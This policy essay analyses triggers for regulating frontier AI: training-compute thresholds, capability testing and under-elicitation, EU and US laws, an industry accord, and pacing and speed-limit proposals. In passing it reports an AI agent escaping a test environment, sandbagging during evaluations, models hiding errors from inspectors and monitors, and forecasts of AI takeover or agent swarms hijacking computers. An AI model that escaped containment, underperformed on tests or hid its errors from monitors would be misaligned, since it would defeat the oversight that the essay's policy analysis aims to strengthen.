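The first argument against acting early is that the evidence is weak. METR's estimate falls from about twofold to 1.4-fold when it includes other developers' models, and 1.4 would be well below Anthropic's threshold. The benchmarks are nearly saturated, and their well-specified tasks may be poor evidence about open-ended research. There is also little controlled evidence. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that its early 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down by 20%. The follow-up gave no reliable answer.

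Even a good test will raise mostly false alarms if crossings are rare. Suppose that evaluators test 20 models a year, that one has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the test wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will raise about two false alarms for each real one. After several costly restrictions with no visible benefit, the public may stop supporting the policy just before it is needed.

Restrictions can also cause deaths and financial losses by delaying better medical research or better tools for repairing software, even though nobody can identify the people harmed. These losses grow with every month a restriction lasts and every country that adopts it, whereas the harm from missing a crossed threshold is often a guess. Someone who wants to justify acting at a 1% probability can always assume a large enough disaster, so the decision rule is only as reliable as its estimates of harm.

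Acting alone may not reduce the danger much either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's prospectus as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without AI-driven research, and that any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. If one country stops its most careful developers while others continue, *e* could be close to zero or negative. The companies that warn about AI also have a stake in how governments respond. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) notes that Anthropic publicly opposed one Californian safety bill, SB 1047, and later endorsed a much weaker one, SB 53. A rule written early may mostly reflect what the largest companies can comply with.

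Waiting can also lead to better rules. For example, a limit on prediction loss could have prohibited GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Anthropic may have crossed the threshold in July, but no disaster followed, and METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from the models involved were low. Much better evidence was available by November, and waiting for it did little apparent harm.

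This is a strong case against taking expensive measures in response to weak signals, but a much weaker one for waiting until harm is visible. An early warning threshold is useful only if there is still time to act after it is crossed, so one would expect a calm period like the one after July. If AI can shorten the time between one generation of systems and the next, the first clear harm may come from a system much more capable than the one officials have been studying.

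Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, calls for pulling the emergency brakes almost immediately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If that forecast has even a modest chance of being right, an eight-month decision process could take most or all of the available time. But METR's findings do not establish the forecast. Davidson treats them as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence.

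A government does not have to choose between ignoring a 10% probability and stopping the industry. The rule applies separately to each measure, because their false alarms cost very different amounts. With invented costs, it might give:

| Measure | Harm it prevents, relative to a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential access to internal tests and forecasts | 99 times | 1% |
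| Stronger security and a short delay before wider use | 9 times | 10% |
| A halt to training more capable models | Equal | 50% |

On this view, the evidence from last summer already justified access to Anthropic's private figures, whether or not it justified anything more. The government could also prepare the more burdensome measures without using them, by drafting the rules, hiring evaluators and agreeing on terms with other countries. If this preparation cut *L* from eight months to two, the overshoot at the faster growth rate would fall from 19-fold to about 6-fold, even if tests did not improve.

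## What do laws, agreements and proposed limits measure?

Any law that restricts powerful AI needs a trigger, a fact that brings its duties into force. Existing laws mostly use the amount of computation used to train a model. Company policies use the results of capability tests, and proposals from late 2026 would add comparisons with people and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Under-elicitation, the failure of a test to bring out a model's full capability, can keep any rule based on test scores from applying when it should, but it doesn't affect measures of training computation.

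### Training computation

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature first passed a version based partly on the cost of training, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the act close to California's law.

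Developers can estimate the number before they start. For a standard language model:

**Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European limit of 10²⁵. An inspector can check this estimate against the hardware. A group of 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days if they ran at 40% of that speed. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide because someone has to buy, house and power them.

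The count is a much worse guide to what the finished system can do. The European and Californian rules include computation spent on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a small amount of extra computation can have a large effect. Davidson and colleagues estimated that teaching a model to use tools could improve its results on some benchmarks as much as a 20-fold increase in training computation, while adding only 0.1% to the computation used. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the European limit, could then do as well on those tests as one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the American limit.

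Computation a model uses while working on a task doesn't count at all. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget alone lengthened one model's time horizon sixfold.

Better training methods also weaken a fixed limit. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, too few to trigger even the European rule. Legislators could lower the limit, but it would then cover more harmless models.

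Statutes take time to change. Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses" in the years Congress can take to act. The EU partly avoids this problem because the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation. It can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

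Under-elicitation can still affect a compute rule indirectly. Legislators base the limit on what models of that size seem able to do, so weak tests will lead them to set it too high. In the EU, a developer whose model is above the limit can also argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the developer supports that argument with low test scores, the Commission needs to know how hard it tried to raise them.

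### Duties to test well

Computation mainly determines which developers have duties. Under the AI Act, those with systemic-risk models must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply, explicitly tells them to minimise under-elicitation. The main company frameworks have similar clauses, although their wording differs. As of 2025, they compared as follows:

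| Document | Whose skill the testers should match | What the testers should use |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario | State-of-the-art elicitation, such as more inference compute, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, with precautions against sandbagging |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The adversary in the company's threat model | The most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses and the best available scaffolds |
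| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A "realistic attacker" | Versions without safety training, with at least basic fine-tuning for instructions, tools and low refusals |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Nobody specific | "Appropriate" scaffolding and other improvements, with alerts set below the dangerous level |

The European wording is the most demanding because "state of the art" gets stricter as testers find better methods, while a company can decide for itself what is "appropriate". Anthropic's minimum is the easiest to check because an auditor can ask whether the fine-tuning took place. But none of these clauses sets a budget in tokens, money or staff time. A developer could stop at 2 million tokens per task and argue that a realistic attacker would too, even if the model would have crossed the threshold with 50 million.

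A rule could require a minimum amount of spending on each task, such as METR's recommendation of at least twice what a person would be paid to do it. An auditor could check the spending from the bills, but the minimum would need regular updates, and meeting it would not guarantee a good scaffold.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment that companies use to apply their frameworks:

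- **Relative assessments** compare a new model with one already considered safe.
- **Bottleneck assessments** test whether the model can help with a step that would otherwise stop an attacker, such as laboratory work.
- **Threat simulations** have people attempt much of a harmless version of the attack, with and without the model.

Relative assessments take the least effort, but under-elicitation can still distort them when testers treat both models equally, because the new model may gain more from good elicitation than the old one. In a hypothetical example, both models score 30% with a plain prompt, so the new one looks as safe as the old. With a good scaffold, the old model scores 35% and the new one 60%. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large token budgets makes this a realistic concern.

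A threat simulation avoids some of these mistakes because the participants can correct the model and try other approaches. But if they are novices who have never used an AI agent, they may miss abilities that an experienced user would find quickly.

Developers also have a financial reason not to test thoroughly. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and one spends $2 million on elicitation while the other spends $20,000. The first finds that its model is above the threshold and has to delay the release. The second reports a reassuring score and takes the first company's customers. Thorough testing only helps the first company if someone checks the second company's tests.

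California's SB 53 may make company policies vaguer. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow their own framework. This gives some force to promises that used to be voluntary. But a company takes much less risk by promising only "appropriate" elicitation, because one that promises 50 million tokens per task could be fined for using 40 million.

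### When the regulator does the testing

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power to judge compliance when a developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the AI Act's scientific panel. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

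This removes the developer's control over the result, but only if the Commission gets enough access. The Act lets it request access through the developer's programming interface or by further technical means, including source code. An interface to the public version would be inadequate for many tests because that version refuses some requests and limits fine-tuning. The Commission would do better to ask for a version that rarely refuses, the developer's best scaffold and the records of its highest-scoring runs.

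Officials also have to decide which models to investigate. If a developer's weak tests make a model look harmless, the Commission may never choose to test it. Occasional random evaluations would give developers a reason to test properly even when nobody has raised an alarm.

### An accord without numbers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has no capability threshold. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

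1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-regulate. The text allows for later laws or regulations, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

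Under-elicitation could go undetected at all four layers. A company's procedure might be to test every new model with a plain prompt and report any score above 60%. The internal team confirms that staff ran the test, the auditor confirms that they reported the score correctly, and the board receives a report that shows no problems. Nobody has asked whether a better scaffold would have raised the score from 30% to 70%. The external auditor could ask, but the accord sets no standard of elicitation for the auditor to apply.

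Britain's proposal is at an earlier stage. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, but has not proposed a capability measure or a level at which governments would act. If the independent checks include elicitation to a stated standard, the compact could fill the gap in the American accord.

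### Amodei's speed limit

Before the White House meeting, Amodei (2026) had set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Democratic countries would then coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, and try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. They could see failed experiments, unreleased models and elicitation work that testers without that access would not hear about.

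At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, describes them in terms that show what would trigger each:

| Principle | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A frontier model starts training or internal use | The company assesses the risks and discloses serious incidents |
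| Testing and auditing | A company is at or near the frontier | Government or licensed testers can block release or internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | A company is at or near the frontier | Outsiders get employee-like access |
| Speed limit | A new model is significantly more capable | The company waits before using it to improve the next one |
| Pacing | A model passes a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security | The company can't train or deploy it |

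Weak testing cannot easily undermine the first and third principles, because they apply to leading companies whatever their models score. Requiring an assessment before internal use also covers the time when a company is using a model internally but has not yet released it, which pre-release tests miss.

The speed limit depends much more on measurement. Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

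If a company produced such a model every 120 days and did no capability research while waiting, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller because the company could continue its research with the previous model.

The law would also have to define "significantly more capable". Suppose it meant a rise of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which once corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A company could avoid the wait by testing its new model with a small token budget and reporting a rise of four points. Preventing this requires good elicitation. The company could also train a series of models that each improved by four points, unless the law compared each model with the last one that triggered a wait. Even with honest testing, it would often be unclear whether a model had improved by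 five points, since the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score was 6.5 points wide.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Altman and president Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They published it on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

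OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures. Kaplan would combine tests of capability, evasion and research speed. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes its current legal effect, but the two principles could support real limits if the companies agreed on a number and who would enforce it.

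Altman and Brockman argue that companies need to follow the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. When an agent escaped from a test environment in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". An agreement could spread that burden across the industry, but only if other companies could tell whether OpenAI was keeping to it.

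### Could "smarter than people" be a legal test?

A court would need to know which people, at which tasks and by how much. None of the existing scales answers all three questions:

- **Perplexity** has no meaningful human level, so OpenAI's suggested measure can't show how far a model exceeds people.
- **The AGI score and the Levels of AGI** both have a top mark, so they can't show how far beyond people a system has gone.
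- **Combined indices** have no upper limit, but their human reference points depend on very few results.
- **Time horizons** don't show who is smarter, because a person can also do 40-hour tasks.

The combined indices come closest, because researchers could add better human baselines to them. A legislature could then set the limit at a certain number of points above the score of a stated group of experts. But a model could be far better than any person at breaking into computers and still stay below the limit because it was poor at other tasks, such as counting mugs.

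The human baseline could also change. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman saying that the limits can increase "as human capabilities grow". That is reasonable if people learn to supervise AI better, but it could make the limit meaningless if human capabilities include what people can do with AI's help.

Suppose experts solve 40% of a set of problems alone and 70% with an approved AI, and the limit is 20 points above human performance. A new model that scores 85% exceeds the limit based on unaided experts (60%) but not the one based on assisted experts (90%). Once developers release the new model, experts who use it can score at least 85%, so the assisted limit rises to at least 105%, which no model can exceed. A workable law would have to name a fixed set of tools that people may use in the comparison.

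Whether people can supervise a system is probably a better legal test than whether it is smarter than they are. Evaluators could tell a model to hide errors in its work, then measure how many a team of inspectors found with stated tools and in a stated time. The law could require the inspectors to find 90% of the errors, for instance. This is close to OpenAI's idea for the first threshold, and the company has run similar tests on GPT-6 Astra, with an AI monitor as the inspector.

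Evaluators could still under-elicit the model. If it makes only clumsy attempts to hide its errors, the inspectors will look better than they are, so the evaluators would have to train or prompt it to hide them well. But the test at least measures what Altman and Brockman want to preserve, which is people's ability to stay in control.

### Limiting the computation for AI research

Governments could also limit how much computation companies use to develop better AI. The limit would cover experiments and the AI agents that carry out research, but not the computation used to serve customers. It would apply to safe and dangerous models alike, so governments wouldn't first have to decide whether a particular model is dangerous, and a company couldn't avoid the limit with a favourable safety assessment.

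Cotra's analysis of research speed gives a rough idea of how large the reduction would have to be. If labour and computation for experiments matter equally:

**Pace of research ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments)**

If AI agents do enough work to quadruple research labour, the pace of research doubles. Cutting the computation for experiments to a quarter would return the pace to its original level. If labour rose ninefold, computation would have to be cut to a ninth. These figures would change if AI agents learned to get the same information from fewer experiments.

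Checking compliance with the limit requires no elicitation, because inspectors would count chips and the hours they run. Setting the limit at the right level is harder, since someone has to estimate how much labour AI already adds. Inspectors would also have to identify the purpose of each computation. Companies use the same chips to train models, answer customers and study safety, and an experiment on monitoring could also produce a more capable model. A company could evade the limit by relabelling research as product development or renting computers abroad.

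A cap on a company's total computation would be easier to check because it leaves less room for relabelling, but it would also restrict useful services for customers.

### Comparing the triggers

Amodei's speed limit is a response to faster research, and Anthropic's own policy already uses research speed as a warning sign. The three main kinds of trigger have different weaknesses:

| Trigger | How early is it available? | Can outsiders verify it? | How easily can a company game it? |
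|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training starts | Largely, from chip records, electricity use and training logs | With some effort, by using more efficient methods or moving work to post-training and inference |
| Tested capability | During or after training | They can repeat a success but can't prove an ability is absent | Easily, by testing with weak elicitation |
| Observed research speed | After several months of faster progress | With difficulty, because the best evidence is internal and confidential | Fairly easily, by choosing a favourable baseline or withholding data |

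Training computation is best used to decide who must report and accept inspections. These requirements are a fairly light burden when applied by mistake, so the limit can be low enough to include models that later turn out to be harmless. Capability tests give a better reason for expensive safeguards because they relate to a particular danger. Research speed is a poor reason to restrict any one model, but officials can use it to decide how soon to repeat the tests and to judge whether their response time is still short enough.

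Combining measures of training computation with capability tests also makes cheating harder. If a developer reports a fivefold increase in training computation but no improvement in its test results, regulators should ask for better elicitation before they believe the results.

### The case against capability triggers

Some critics think capability triggers are too permissive, because development continues until someone shows that a system has crossed the threshold, and tests can easily miss this. Some researchers instead want an international agreement to prevent superintelligence until it can be developed safely. They accept the costs to industry and financial markets because they think racing ahead is more dangerous. Such an agreement wouldn't require proof that each new model was dangerous, but it would still require measurement, because it would need a definition of the forbidden systems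 and probably limits on training computation to enforce it.

Others think that slowing the leading American companies would mostly help their competitors. According to Parekh, Amodei has observed that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a legally required wait delayed them by a full three months with each generation of models, two to four generations could eliminate that lead. In response, Amodei proposes combining pacing with export controls and attempts at international coordination. The objection is weaker if the wait delays companies by much less than three months in practice, or if China accepts similar limits.

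Another concern is who sets the threshold. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that commercial incentives drive the race and that regulation can change them, but that the companies winning the race shouldn't regulate themselves. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) notes that Altman backed OpenAI's proposal for common limits, and OpenAI would also help choose the measure and the initial threshold. A company could honestly support a rule and still prefer the version that its own models pass. This is a strong argument for having a regulator set the threshold, but not an argument against having a threshold.

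Regulators could also respond to incidents, such as an agent breaking into a system without permission, rather than to capability scores. Evaluators would not need to elicit the ability involved, because the model would already have used it in the real world. The slowdowns of late 2026 suggest that companies sometimes respond to incidents and sometimes act out of general caution. OpenAI's September pause followed an escape from a test environment. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January, mainly to improve security and alignment, and said that no particular incident had caused the delay.

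Incidents are a sensible additional trigger, particularly because they can show that testing failed, but they are a poor substitute for capability triggers when the first incident could be a catastrophe. In his first essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one in an earlier OpenAI incident might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If that forecast is even partly right, a rule triggered by such an attack would apply only after the attackers controlled the machines.
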